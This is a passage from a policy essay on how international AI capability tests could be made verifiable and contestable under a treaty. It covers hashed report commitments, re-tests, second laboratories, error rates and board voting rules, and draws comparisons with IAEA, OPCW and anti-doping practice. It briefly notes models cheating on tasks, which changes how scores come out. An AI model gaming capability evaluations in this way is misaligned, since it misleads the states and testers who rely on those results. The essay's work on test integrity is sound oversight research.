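where R is the full report, r is a long random number, ‖ means that the two are joined together, and H is a standard function such as SHA-256. If the body later opens the report to an expert, it hands over R and r. The expert recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the published one.

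The random number keeps the contents secret. Without it, a rival who knew the report's standard wording could fill in each of the 401 possible scores from the invented test, calculate the fingerprint of each version and see which one matched.

A dishonest body would have to prepare two different reports with the same fingerprint beforehand. For SHA-256, the best known general method needs about 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second. The body could far more easily publish several fingerprints and later reveal whichever report suited it, so the treaty should allow only one fingerprint for each numbered test.

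A single fingerprint forces the body to open all of the report or none. To release parts, it can divide the report into, say, 1,024 passages and hash each with its own random number. It then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint remains. To prove that a passage was in the original, the body reveals the passage, its random number and

log₂ 1,024 = 10

other hashes. The remaining passages stay secret. A state that doubted the verdict could see the table of scores without seeing how the model broke into anything.

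In the Salisbury case, the OPCW could have published a fingerprint of the control sample's recipe before the laboratories received it. When Lavrov raised BZ, it could have revealed the recipe and proved to everyone that its staff had planned weeks earlier to include 3Q, and had not invented the explanation afterwards. This would not have answered Kholstov's question about why they chose that substance, nor would it have proved that the real samples were free of it. An AI testing body could commit to its list of reference models in the same way.

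The technique guarantees only that a document has not changed, not that the report is true or that its summary is accurate. The body might also refuse to release the report or claim to have lost it. To prevent this, it could deposit encrypted copies with several states and divide the key among five custodians so that any three could reconstruct it. Two custodians acting together could then neither leak the report nor block its release. The tested state would still have to accept that its rivals held encrypted copies of its secrets, which they could read if the key were stolen or the encryption later proved weak.

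## Contesting a result by re-testing or a second laboratory

The result in a report may be wrong even when a published fingerprint proves that nobody has rewritten the report. The tested state is likely to dispute a verdict of "above", while a rival state is likely to dispute a verdict of "below".

### Grounds for a challenge

Both states can attack the same parts of a test from opposite sides:

| Ground | Tested state, against "above" | Rival state, against "below" |
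|---|---|---|
| Version | The testers ran an experimental version that no customer will get | The developer handed over a weaker version |
| Faulty task | The model found a password that somebody had left on the machine | A crashed server counted as a failure |
| Scoring | Cheating counted as success | Refusals counted as failures, or the scoring program misread correct answers |
| Elicitation | Testers gave hints, or a budget beyond any real attacker's | Testers gave too little time or poor tools |
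| Chance | The model was lucky | The model was unlucky |

Excessive elicitation is usually the weakest of these complaints. It has some merit if a tester told the model which machine to attack next, because the result is then partly the tester's work. A large testing budget is a fair objection only if no plausible attacker could afford it, and states should set that budget limit when they define the threshold.

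The other complaints can be valid. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a project by nine members of the international network of testing institutes. One half of the project tested two open-weight models on hacking exercises. According to UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, the models met faults in their virtual machines on 13–40% of the tasks they failed. In the 100-task example, a model with 41 successes has 59 failures, and at the same rates about 8 to 24 of those would involve faults. A single extra success would change the verdict from "below" to "inconclusive". The rival would still have to show that a fault caused a failure, since the models could have solved the affected tasks in other ways.

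In the other half of the project, models faced tasks that could lead to fraud or leaks of private information. Two AI judges and human annotators decided whether the models behaved safely. Depending on the judge and the language, the AI judges disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, and were usually more lenient. The human annotators sometimes disagreed with one another too. States could therefore dispute the scoring of a close result in good faith.

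A complaint about elicitation can look convincing and still be wrong. On the harder of the two hacking tests, Model E used up its 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts, which suggests that the limit kept it from showing its full ability. But in 2025 Seah and colleagues found that doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, however, lists a 2026 study in which higher limits did change the measured ability of AI agents. The testing body should settle such a complaint by rerunning some of the tasks with a higher token limit.

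A pass/fail verdict gives a state almost no grounds for contesting the result. The state whose model was tested is better placed than its rival, because its developer can run similar tests on the model and may have logs of the original test. A graded level lets both sides dispute the criteria if the testing body publishes them. A full technical report usually gives them enough detail to dispute the version tested, the scoring, the elicitation and the role of chance, but only the transcripts can show that a particular task was faulty. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records the institutes' view that reports should allow others to replicate the results, which is difficult when the tasks are secret.

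The procedure for challenging a result should depend on the form of the report. A state that has the full technical report can be asked to name a fault and point to the evidence. A state that has only a pass/fail verdict cannot give reasons, so it needs the right to one re-test per model without giving any.

### Repeating the test

A re-test must use the same model under the same conditions, so the testing body has to preserve the weights, or at least their hash, along with the safeguards, tools, token limits, simulated networks and scoring program. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' report on its first joint exercise, warns that even the hardware and the degree of compression can affect results.

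If the developer keeps the only copy of the weights, it can make a re-test impossible by deleting them. The treaty could discourage this by changing the verdict to "inconclusive" when the preserved version is missing. A stored copy could be stolen, so states should have a short, fixed period to lodge a challenge, after which the body deletes any copy it holds.

The body then has to choose between the original tasks and fresh ones. In the invented cyber test, the model made ten attempts on each of 40 networks and scored 56%. The spread of its results implies an average run-to-run variance of about 0.113 on a single network. The standard error from this source alone is

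√(0.113 / 400) ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 points, compared with 6 points when the choice of networks is also left to chance. The difference between two scores has a standard error √2 times as large. A second test should therefore differ from the first by no more than

1.96 × √2 × 1.7 ≈ 5 points on the same networks, or

1.96 × √2 × 6 ≈ 17 points on fresh ones,

in 95% of cases. If the model scored 45% on the original networks, something about the model or the procedure has probably changed. On fresh networks, 45% could easily be chance.

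The original tasks are better for checking the version, the procedure and the scoring. Fresh tasks are better if a state claims that the first set was unusually easy or hard, or that the model had seen it in training. They are also safer if the developer may have recorded the first set.

Repeating one disputed task settles little, because a model can solve the same task on one attempt and fail it on another. Seah and colleagues found that, on the easier hacking test, this happened with 45 of the 79 tasks for Model F and 39 for Model E. They also found that the uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so more attempts at the same tasks are a poor substitute for new tasks.

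### How many attempts

Suppose the tested state can ask for fresh 100-task tests until its model passes. A model exactly at the threshold has a 4.4% chance of false clearance on each test, so it fails to get clearance 95.6% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of five clears it is

1 − 0.956⁵ ≈ 1 − 0.80 = 20%.

The tested state could then publicise the one favourable result and dismiss the other four as faulty.

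A rival with the same right could do even more damage. A model with a true success rate of 40% gets clearance 62% of the time. If the rival can demand five tests and only one of them has to go its way, it succeeds with probability

1 − 0.62⁵ ≈ 91%.

The remedy is to pool the results and apply one decision rule to the total. With five tests, or 500 tasks, a model is rated "below" if it succeeds on 231 or fewer (46.2%). A model at the threshold then has about a 4.9% chance of being wrongly cleared, while a model with a 40% success rate is cleared more than 99% of the time. The extra tests make the verdict more accurate without giving anyone extra chances to be cleared.

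With a single re-test, the pooled total is 200 tasks and the cut-off is 87 successes. The chance of false clearance is 3.8%, and the 40% model is cleared 86% of the time.

These figures assume that the pooled verdict always replaces the first one. If only the tested state can ask for a re-test, it will keep a favourable first verdict and contest any other. The model at the threshold then has two routes to clearance, and its total chance rises to

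4.4% + 2.3% = 6.7%,

where 2.3% is the chance that it misses clearance on the first test but gets it on the pooled total. If the rival can also contest a clearance, and both sides always use their right, every verdict ends up resting on 200 tasks and the error returns to 3.8%. Giving both sides the same right therefore improves the accuracy of the test as well as its fairness.

If the first test was faulty, for example because the servers crashed, pooling its score with the second test's would dilute the error without removing it. The body should discard faulty runs before pooling, whether they ended in success or failure, and replace them with new ones.

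### Three joint exercises

A re-test by the same laboratory may repeat its mistakes, which is the main reason to involve a second one. The institutes' first joint exercise, the 2024 test of Llama-3.1 405B, remains a useful example. The American, British and Singaporean teams compared their scores:

| Institute | School mathematics | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2% (89.9% before debugging) | 77.5 |
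| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 82.7 |

On the mathematics test, the three teams exchanged code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how their programs extracted answers from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points. If the threshold had been 92%, debugging would have moved Singapore's estimate from below the line to above it without any change to the model.

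The reading scores, by contrast, differed because the American team let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two teams used basic instructions. No team had made a mistake that debugging could fix. Only the American score would have exceeded a threshold of 80. States that want comparable verdicts from two laboratories have to agree beforehand on how to elicit the model's abilities, or define the threshold in terms of the best score that any competent laboratory obtains.

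The exercise also shows that laboratories can agree on a wrong result. The teams looked for an error because their scores differed. If all three had used Singapore's original code, they would probably have agreed on a score that was too low. Between rivals, the laboratory with the inconvenient score may also come under pressure to find a "bug". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes raised the idea of registering methods before a test, which would at least make later changes visible.

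*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, describes a second exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. It tested whether models that follow safety rules in English also do so in other languages. The institutes used that experience to improve the scoring in the third exercise. They used two AI judges instead of one, and kept the judges' assessments separate from the main sheet to avoid influencing the human annotators.

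For the hacking tasks in that third exercise, published in July 2025, the British, Australian and European testers first ran a common baseline to make sure their set-ups agreed. Each then varied something different, such as the token limit or the randomness of the model's answers. Other institutes divided up the analysis. Dividing the work this way was efficient for learning about methods, but it gave the institutes less opportunity to contradict one another. For the harder hacking test, the testers used CAISI's implementation, so any error in it could have affected everyone's results.

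The two published accounts differ in a way that shows why a challenger needs the underlying data. Seah and colleagues report that Model E did worse as its answers became more random and that Model F was hardly affected. UK AISI's summary reverses the two models, with Model F declining. The labels were probably swapped by accident, but if either model had been under dispute, a state with only the summary would have drawn the wrong conclusion about it.

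### The assessment of Kimi K3

The United States and Britain have since tested a Chinese model together. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the two institutes published UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. They compared it with GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model as of June, and with the leading American models:

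| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Full control of the target program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | not stated | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | Step 17 | Step 11 | Step 28.5 |

The American average on ExploitBench comes from *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). The benchmark gives credit for partial progress towards an attack on Chrome's V8 engine, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without ever gaining full control.

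This was shared work rather than independent replication. The institutes published a single set of scores and did not state which of them had run which test, so a sceptical state cannot check a British result against an American one. Endorsement by two governments makes a careless mistake less likely, but the assessment still counts as one measurement.

That state could challenge the result on several grounds. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a selection of their cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability rests on ExploitBench alone. The network attack result is also uncertain, because Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. The institutes acknowledged much of this by calling the results preliminary and giving the overall score a wider interval.

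Moonshot has since published Kimi K3's weights, and ExploitBench is public, so other laboratories can repeat the test. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* announced a plan to test the model on the institute's usual cyber tasks once the weights were out. As of 25 November, the institute's list of posts included no follow-up.

The two institutes came closer to replication with GLM-5.2, which they assessed in separate reports. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6. The British institute found the same on its short tasks, but found the model closer to the older Opus 4.5 on long network attacks. Agreement between separate reports is better evidence than a joint statement, provided the laboratories used different tasks and software.

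The US and UK findings on DeepSeek V4 Pro show how two sound results can seem to contradict each other. CAISI put the model about eight months behind the frontier across five fields, while UK AISI put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in cyber alone. A developer could quote whichever number suited it. A second laboratory therefore has to test the same thing as the first for its result to count as a second opinion.

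A second laboratory should also be politically independent, at least in the view of the state that doubts the result. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* recommends standing joint assessments among American allies, because China would find it harder to dismiss the resulting restrictions as American protectionism. Joint assessments may persuade other allies, but the essay also proposes action to "degrade" China's AI developers, so a Chinese official would have little reason to treat a laboratory in that alliance as neutral.

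### Split samples and second opinions

Chemical weapons inspectors prepare for a dispute when they take a sample. They divide it into eight portions, according to an undated OPCW guide. The inspected state keeps one for reference, the inspectors use two on site, and they set aside the other five in case they need outside analysis. Any outside analysis involves at least two independent accredited laboratories, so no single laboratory determines the outcome. The inspected state can also check a result by testing its own portion.

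Anti-doping officials divide an athlete's urine into two sealed bottles, A and B. If the A sample tests positive, the athlete can ask the laboratory to test the B sample and can attend or send a representative. If the B sample does not confirm the first result, the case normally ends. The same laboratory usually analyses both samples, so the second test protects better against a mix-up or contamination of one bottle than against a flaw in the laboratory's method. For EPO, a banned hormone that is hard to identify, the laboratory must also get a second opinion from an outside expert before it reports a positive result.

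The athlete can contest a positive test, but rival athletes cannot have the B sample opened after a negative one. That suits a system designed mainly to avoid punishing the innocent. In 2006, the American sprinter Marion Jones tested positive for EPO, but she was cleared when her B sample tested negative. The following year she admitted taking a different banned drug around the time of the 2000 Olympics. With a dangerous AI model, recipient states worry more about false clearance, so they would need the right to demand a re-test after a pass.

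An AI model is in some ways well suited to splitting, because its copies are identical and testing does not use it up, but sending copies to eight places would create eight chances of theft. A laboratory can tell what is in a chemical plant's tank from a few millilitres, whereas a copy of a model's weights is the entire product, and anyone who steals it can use it.

Leaving part of the sample with the inspected state also achieves nothing with an AI model, since the developer already has the model. The recipient states lack a copy, and the developer would be least willing to give them one. The second laboratory should therefore go to a secure facility where the model is held and run its own tests there.

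Two competent chemists should find the same substance in a sample, whatever they hoped to find. But an AI score depends on how well the testers elicit the model's capabilities, and no security measure can change that. A low second score therefore does not cancel a sound high score the way a negative B sample cancels a positive A sample.

A re-test can use the same model but needs new tasks, because the testing body can no longer rely on a set the developer might have seen. Before the first test, the body could divide 400 tasks at random into four sealed sets of 100 and publish a fingerprint of each. It would use one set for the original test, keep one for a re-test and one for a second laboratory, and hold the fourth as a spare in case another leaked. Random division makes the sets similar in difficulty on average, and the fingerprints stop the body from choosing an easier set after a dispute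 begins. This would add considerable work, because the body would have to write four times as many tasks for each model it tests.

### Combining two laboratories' verdicts

States also need a rule for cases in which the two laboratories disagree. They could require both laboratories to clear a model. If each gives it a fresh 100-task test, and the results are independent, the chance of clearing a model exactly at the threshold is

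0.044 × 0.044 ≈ 0.2%,

but the chance of clearing the 40% model is only

0.62 × 0.62 ≈ 39%.

The second laboratory has almost eliminated false clearances, at the cost of failing to clear the harmless model about six times in ten. Other rules strike a different balance:

| Rule | Model at the threshold cleared | 40% model cleared |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, at 41 or fewer successes | 4.4% | 62% |
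| Both must clear, each at 41 or fewer | 0.2% | 39% |
| Either one is enough, each at 41 or fewer | 8.7% | 86% |
| Both must clear, each at 45 or fewer | 3.4% | about 75% |
| Pooled results, at 87 or fewer out of 200 | 3.8% | 86% |

Accepting a clearance from either laboratory is the worst choice, since pooling clears the 40% model just as often with less than half the risk of false clearance. If states want two separate verdicts, they can relax each laboratory's cut-off to 45 and still keep the combined error below 5%. States that most fear false clearance might prefer the strictest rule, but it holds back many models that are really below the threshold.

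Pooling is best when the laboratories' results differ only by chance. If one laboratory found 35 successes out of 100 and the other found 60, the pooled score of 95 out of 200 would be "inconclusive" and would obscure the 25-point gap. If the tests were independent and measured the same ability, a gap that large should occur by chance in far fewer than one in a hundred pairs. The laboratories should look for a difference in elicitation or a fault before anyone combines their scores. Separate verdicts with relaxed cut-offs keep such a conflict visible, which is a good reason for rivals to prefer them.

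All of these figures assume that the two laboratories' results are independent, which they are not if the laboratories share tasks. If both use the same 100 tasks, an unusually hard set lowers both scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between their scores, the chance that both clear the model at the threshold rises to about 1%, five times the earlier figure, and the chance for the 40% model rises to about 46%. If the laboratories also used the same prompts and scoring program, and the model always responded in the same way, the second test would repeat the first and the chance of error would return to 4.4%.

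Shared assumptions are harder to detect than shared tasks. If two laboratories both stop at 2.5 million tokens, they will miss an ability that appears at 50 million. The second laboratory should therefore write its own tasks to an agreed specification, use its own software and choose its own elicitation methods, subject to a common minimum. Some results would then differ for uninteresting reasons, as in the 2024 exercise, and the laboratories would need time to explain the differences before issuing a joint verdict.

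### Access to the model

A second laboratory needs access to do any of this, and a government can easily take that access away, as the British institute's experience in autumn 2026 shows.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute for testing. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access. But the institute had been able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

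Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold back new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and quotes an American official defending it as "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was to delay British testing, not to ban it permanently, but a review with no published deadline can keep a second laboratory from testing a model until after its release.

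The American government reversed its policy within weeks. Rozen's *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* relayed the first report on 11 October. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute would be able to test the leading models before release. Asked how long this would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

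Britain is a close ally of the United States, and its institute has tested American models for years. The institute still lost access because the United States requested it, and regained access because British ministers lobbied for it. A laboratory in a rival country would start with less goodwill and would probably ask for access at a worse time, when its government was already disputing a verdict.

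The tested state's willingness to allow a second test will also depend on the verdict. It has every reason to welcome a second laboratory that might reverse a verdict of "above", but after "below" a second test can only hurt it. If access requires the state's consent once the verdict is known, second laboratories will mostly examine verdicts that the tested state dislikes and seldom those that its rivals dislike.

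The treaty should settle access before the first test. It could name the second laboratory, the secure facility, the preserved version of the model and the number of days allowed, and the tested state would agree to these terms when it submits the model. If the state later refused access, the verdict of "below" would lapse and the model would count as untested. This would not force a determined government to grant access, but it would stop that government from benefiting from a clearance that nobody else may check. States that still disagreed after the second test would have to take the dispute to the treaty's governing board.

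## Referring a disputed result to a governing board

A governing board is a committee whose members vote on behalf of their states. It should receive a dispute only after the laboratories have looked for faults and tried to explain any difference between their scores, because most of its members are diplomats and cannot test a model themselves.

### What a vote can settle

Suppose the testing body rates the model in the invented cyber test "inconclusive", and a board of 35 states then votes 20 to 15 that the model is above the threshold. The vote may oblige the tested state to hold back the release, but it does not change how many networks the model can take over or add evidence about the model.

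| Question | Can a board settle it? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did the testers follow the agreed procedure? | Yes | The records of the test |
| Should a laboratory test the model again? | Yes | A reason for doubt, and access to the model |
| What must the tested state do after the verdict? | Yes | The treaty |
| How should testers count cheating in future? | Yes | Technical advice |
| What can the model do? | No | Better tests |

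This distinction can be less clear for scoring rules. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted cheating. A board that picked the scoring rule after seeing those figures would in effect be voting on the model's ability, so any change to the rules should apply only to tests that have not begun.

### The path in the nuclear agency's Statute

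The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Under Article XII.C of the Statute of the IAEA, a problem travels from the inspectors to the United Nations in these steps:

1. Inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff.
2. The Director General passes the report to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states.
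3. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith".
4. The Board reports the non-compliance to all members of the agency, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.
5. If the state does not fully correct the problem "within a reasonable time", the Board may cut off the agency's assistance and ask for materials and equipment back.

The Statute uses "shall" for the first four steps, so the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the procedure as automatic in theory. But *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides the article into similar steps and notes that the Board can take the last ones together or one after another. The Statute sets no deadline in days for any step.

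The Statute also gives the accused state no appeal against the inspectors' report, although a state can take a dispute about the Statute's interpretation or application to the International Court of Justice. The Board decides most questions by a majority of the members present and voting, and the Statute does not stop an accused state with a seat on the Board from voting on its own case.

### The finding against Iran

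On 31 May 2025, the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, sent the Board a 22-page report on four sites in Iran. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, the agency revealed in this report for the first time that it considered the four sites and missing nuclear material directly connected. On 9 June, Grossi said in *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites, and that Iran had not given technically credible explanations. He concluded that an undeclared nuclear programme had operated until the early 2000s. He said only that the agency could not provide assurance that Iran's current programme was exclusively peaceful, which is closer to "inconclusive" than to "above".

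The Board voted three days later. Its resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), found that Iran's failure to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance, and that the agency could not verify that no material had gone to weapons. It did not find that Iran had diverted uranium or was building a bomb. The Board confined itself to matters it could judge from the record, such as whether Iran had answered questions. If a test is inconclusive because the tested state limited access, an AI board could similarly find that the state had broken its duty to cooperate, without claiming to know what the model can do.

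AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reported 19 votes in favour and 11 abstentions, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso against.

### What the detail allowed each side to argue

Iran had already answered the report on 3 June, in 41 numbered comments that the agency circulated as IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). These are four of the disputes:

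| The agency's finding | Iran's answer | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Iran has not explained uranium particles at Varamin and Turquzabad | Sabotage is the likely cause | Experts, if Iran supplied its evidence |
| Containers from Varamin ended up at Turquzabad | One poor-quality satellite image cannot show this | Experts with other images or records |
| Uranium from experiments in 1995–2000 is missing | The laboratory's material has been under agency seal since 2003 | Experts with the accounting records |
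| Iran did not declare nuclear material at Lavisan-Shian | The agency closed this matter in 2004, and the Board closed all past issues in 2015 | The Board |

The answers vary in quality. A seal from 2003 cannot account for uranium that went missing earlier. The objection to the satellite image is fair if the agency had no other evidence that the containers moved. The Board is the right body to decide whether a closed case can be reopened, because the question concerns its own 2015 decision.

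Both sides also quoted selectively. The resolution cites Iran's "extensive sanitization" of sites and its inaccurate explanations. Iran quoted the agency's statement that it had found no credible indications of an ongoing, undeclared, structured programme. The detail the agency provided did not bring the two sides closer, but it helped other members judge Iran's objections. If the agency had sent only the words "not in compliance", Iran could have denied the charge but not criticised the image, and an undecided state would have had no way to tell whether an objection was sound.

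A full report also protects readers against careless summaries. Three accounts of Iran's old programme gave three different sets of sites. Grossi's speech listed Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, the resolution listed Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, and the Institute for Science and International Security listed Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin. The Board decided to publish Grossi's reports along with the resolution, so anyone can look up what he wrote.

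Iran's most useful complaint for a treaty designer is that several claims, including one about cylinders for uranium gas at Varamin, were new and that the agency had never raised them with Iran. Grossi would presumably reply that the agency had sought explanations since 2019, but that does not show that it had asked about the cylinders. An AI testing body could prevent this argument by sending the tested state a draft report and attaching the state's response to the final version.

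### From finding to referral

The Board took 12 days to act on Grossi's report but 454 days to refer its finding to the Security Council. The June 2025 resolution left the timing and content of the referral for later. According to Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution*, diplomats said the referral would take a second resolution, as it had after the Board's first finding against Iran. The gap was much shorter that time, with the finding on 24 September 2005 and the referral in February 2006, according to Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026).

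Iran first responded to the resolution in June 2025 by announcing plans for a new enrichment plant (UN Geneva, 2025). Israel began bombing Iran the day after the vote, and the United States joined the attack later that month. An Israeli attack had seemed likely before the vote, so the timing alone does not show that the resolution caused it. By the end of June, the IAEA had decided to withdraw all its inspectors from Iran for safety reasons (IAEA, 2025).

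Another resolution, in November, demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium and its bombed nuclear sites. It passed by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, according to JURIST's *International Atomic Energy Agency demands Iran disclose nuclear status* (2025). Davenport (2025) reported in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume. In January, IAEA (2026) warned Iran that the agency could not rule out diversion without declarations and access. States that received a verdict of "below" on a model that nobody could test would face the same difficulty. The agency stopped almost all its checks in Iran after the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026.

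The Board finally voted for referral on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia, China and Niger opposed it, according to Al-Monitor (2026). According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the Board asked Grossi to send the Security Council his latest report as well as the resolutions, so the Council would receive evidence along with the verdict. Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool" and suggested that inspections were impossible during the war, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

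In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors of the referral (the United States, Britain, France and Germany) said that the Board had repeatedly postponed an obligation so that Iran would have time to change course. They did not mention that they had drafted the June 2025 resolution that first postponed it. The delay had a sensible purpose, since American and Iranian negotiators were talking in June 2025. But the delay of 454 days was about twice the time between OpenAI's first model treated as High in cybersecurity and its first treated as Critical. An AI board that waited that long would be ruling on a model that its developer had already replaced.

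### The session on Syria

The OPCW's council faced a similar dispute in July 2020. An OPCW investigation team had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were responsible for several chemical attacks in late March 2017. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) describes this as the first time that the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member of using chemical weapons. Syria denied using them.

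The council adopted a decision against Syria by 29 votes to 3, with 9 abstentions. The vote determined what Syria had to do next, including declaring its remaining chemical weapons within 90 days, but it could not establish who had carried out the attacks. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference of all member states suspended its voting rights.

The decision rule "reasonable grounds" suits investigators who weigh witness accounts, samples and munition fragments, but because it gives no number, one reader may take it to mean a probability of 60% and another 95%. An AI testing body can state its error rate as a number, and it should, because a vague standard gives the losing side one more thing to dispute.

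Arms Control Law calls the OPCW council's vote a large majority, but the decision passed with only one vote to spare. The council needs two thirds of all its 41 members, or 28 votes, to decide matters of substance. If two supporters had abstained, the decision would have failed on the same evidence. If the IAEA Board had the same rule, it would need 24 votes. Its June 2025 finding against Iran would then have failed, and its September 2026 referral would have fallen one vote short.

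### Two default rules for a re-test

The result of a vote also depends on which side has to win enough votes. Under the nuclear test-ban treaty, which is not in force, a state that wants an on-site inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the council's 51 members. The treaty also gives states a chance to resolve a suspicion through consultation and clarification before anyone requests an inspection (CTBTO, 2023).

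The Chemical Weapons Convention reverses the default. When one state demands a "challenge inspection" of another, the inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of all council members vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may stop it only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.

Suppose a bloc of 15 states on a 51-member AI board requests a re-test of a model that the testing body has rated "below". The tested state belongs to a rival bloc of 18, and the remaining 18 states belong to neither bloc. Six of these unaligned states support the re-test, and 12 abstain.

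| Default | Votes needed | Votes cast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No re-test unless the board approves | 30 in favour | 15 + 6 = 21 in favour | No re-test |
| Re-test unless the board stops it | 39 against | 18 against | Re-test |

Under the approval rule, the rival bloc would need 15 of the 18 unaligned votes to get a re-test. Under the stopping rule, the tested state's bloc could not block one even if every unaligned state joined it, because the two groups have 18 votes each and their total of 36 is too few. Any 13 states can keep a request alive by not voting against it, so either bloc could always get a re-test.

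An abstention counts as a refusal under one rule and as consent under the other. Between 22% and 34% of the members abstained in the votes on Iran and Syria. Abstentions by governments that want to avoid offending a powerful state would therefore decide many cases.

The stopping rule is better for a single re-test, which does much less harm than wrongly clearing a dangerous model. Requests should be limited, since each one uses up held-out tasks. No state demanded a challenge inspection in the chemical convention's first 25 years, which suggests that a permissive rule need not lead to many requests. States might be more willing to request an AI re-test, though, as it doesn't send inspectors to a rival's military base. Heavier measures, such as a long suspension of a release, should require a majority of the board in favour.

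States also have to agree on what evidence a request may use. The test-ban treaty accepts data from the international monitoring system and from states' own satellites and sensors. Some negotiators opposed allowing national data because states with better equipment could use it in a discriminatory way, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article IV*. An AI treaty would face the same objection, since a state with its own testing institute could find grounds for a challenge that a poorer state would miss.

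### Choices for a treaty's designers

If an appeal suspends the verdict, the losing side will appeal every time. Suppose appeals take 12 weeks and a developer replaces its model after 26. By appealing an "above" verdict, the developer could sell the model for 46% of its commercial life, even if the complaint had no merit. From December 2019, the World Trade Organization's appeals body had too few judges to hear cases, so a state that lost before a panel could appeal and leave the ruling unresolved indefinitely.

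The verdict should therefore stand during an appeal, whichever side it favours. An exception seems necessary for publishing a model's weights, which a developer should have to delay until the appeal period ends. If the board overturns a verdict of "below", the developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Excluding the two parties from the vote, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for challenge inspections, looks fair but changes little when states vote in blocs, because each bloc loses one vote. It can even make a re-test harder to approve if the rule requires a fixed number of votes in favour. If a re-test needs 30 votes out of 51, excluding the parties removes the requesting state's vote in favour but doesn't help the re-test by removing the tested state, since not voting has the same effect as voting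 against. The board would need to lower the required number when it excludes the parties.

The IAEA's outgoing Board reserves seats on the next Board for the members most advanced in nuclear technology. An AI board formed this way would always include the United States and China, which would also be a problem because their models would cause most of the disputes.

An expert panel could answer the technical questions before the board votes. Its members would read the transcripts and say whether, for example, a server fault had changed the result. Suppose a panel has five independent members and each is right 80% of the time. The majority is then right with probability

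10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%.

If each bloc appoints two members and tells them how to vote, their votes cancel out and the chair decides alone, so the panel is right only 80% of the time. The experts' independence therefore matters more than equal numbers from each side. States could agree on a list of experts before any dispute and draw the panel from it by lot. The board could decide how to act on the panel's answers, but it should not be able to change them.

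A panel also reduces the risk of a leak, because fewer people need to see restricted details. The IAEA's Statute forbids staff to disclose industrial secrets they learn at work, but this duty is "subject to their responsibilities to the Agency", which include reporting to the Board. A testing body could show the panel everything and give the board the panel's written reasons, with the secret tasks and methods of attack removed. All board members should receive the same text, as the dispute over the Salisbury reports showed.

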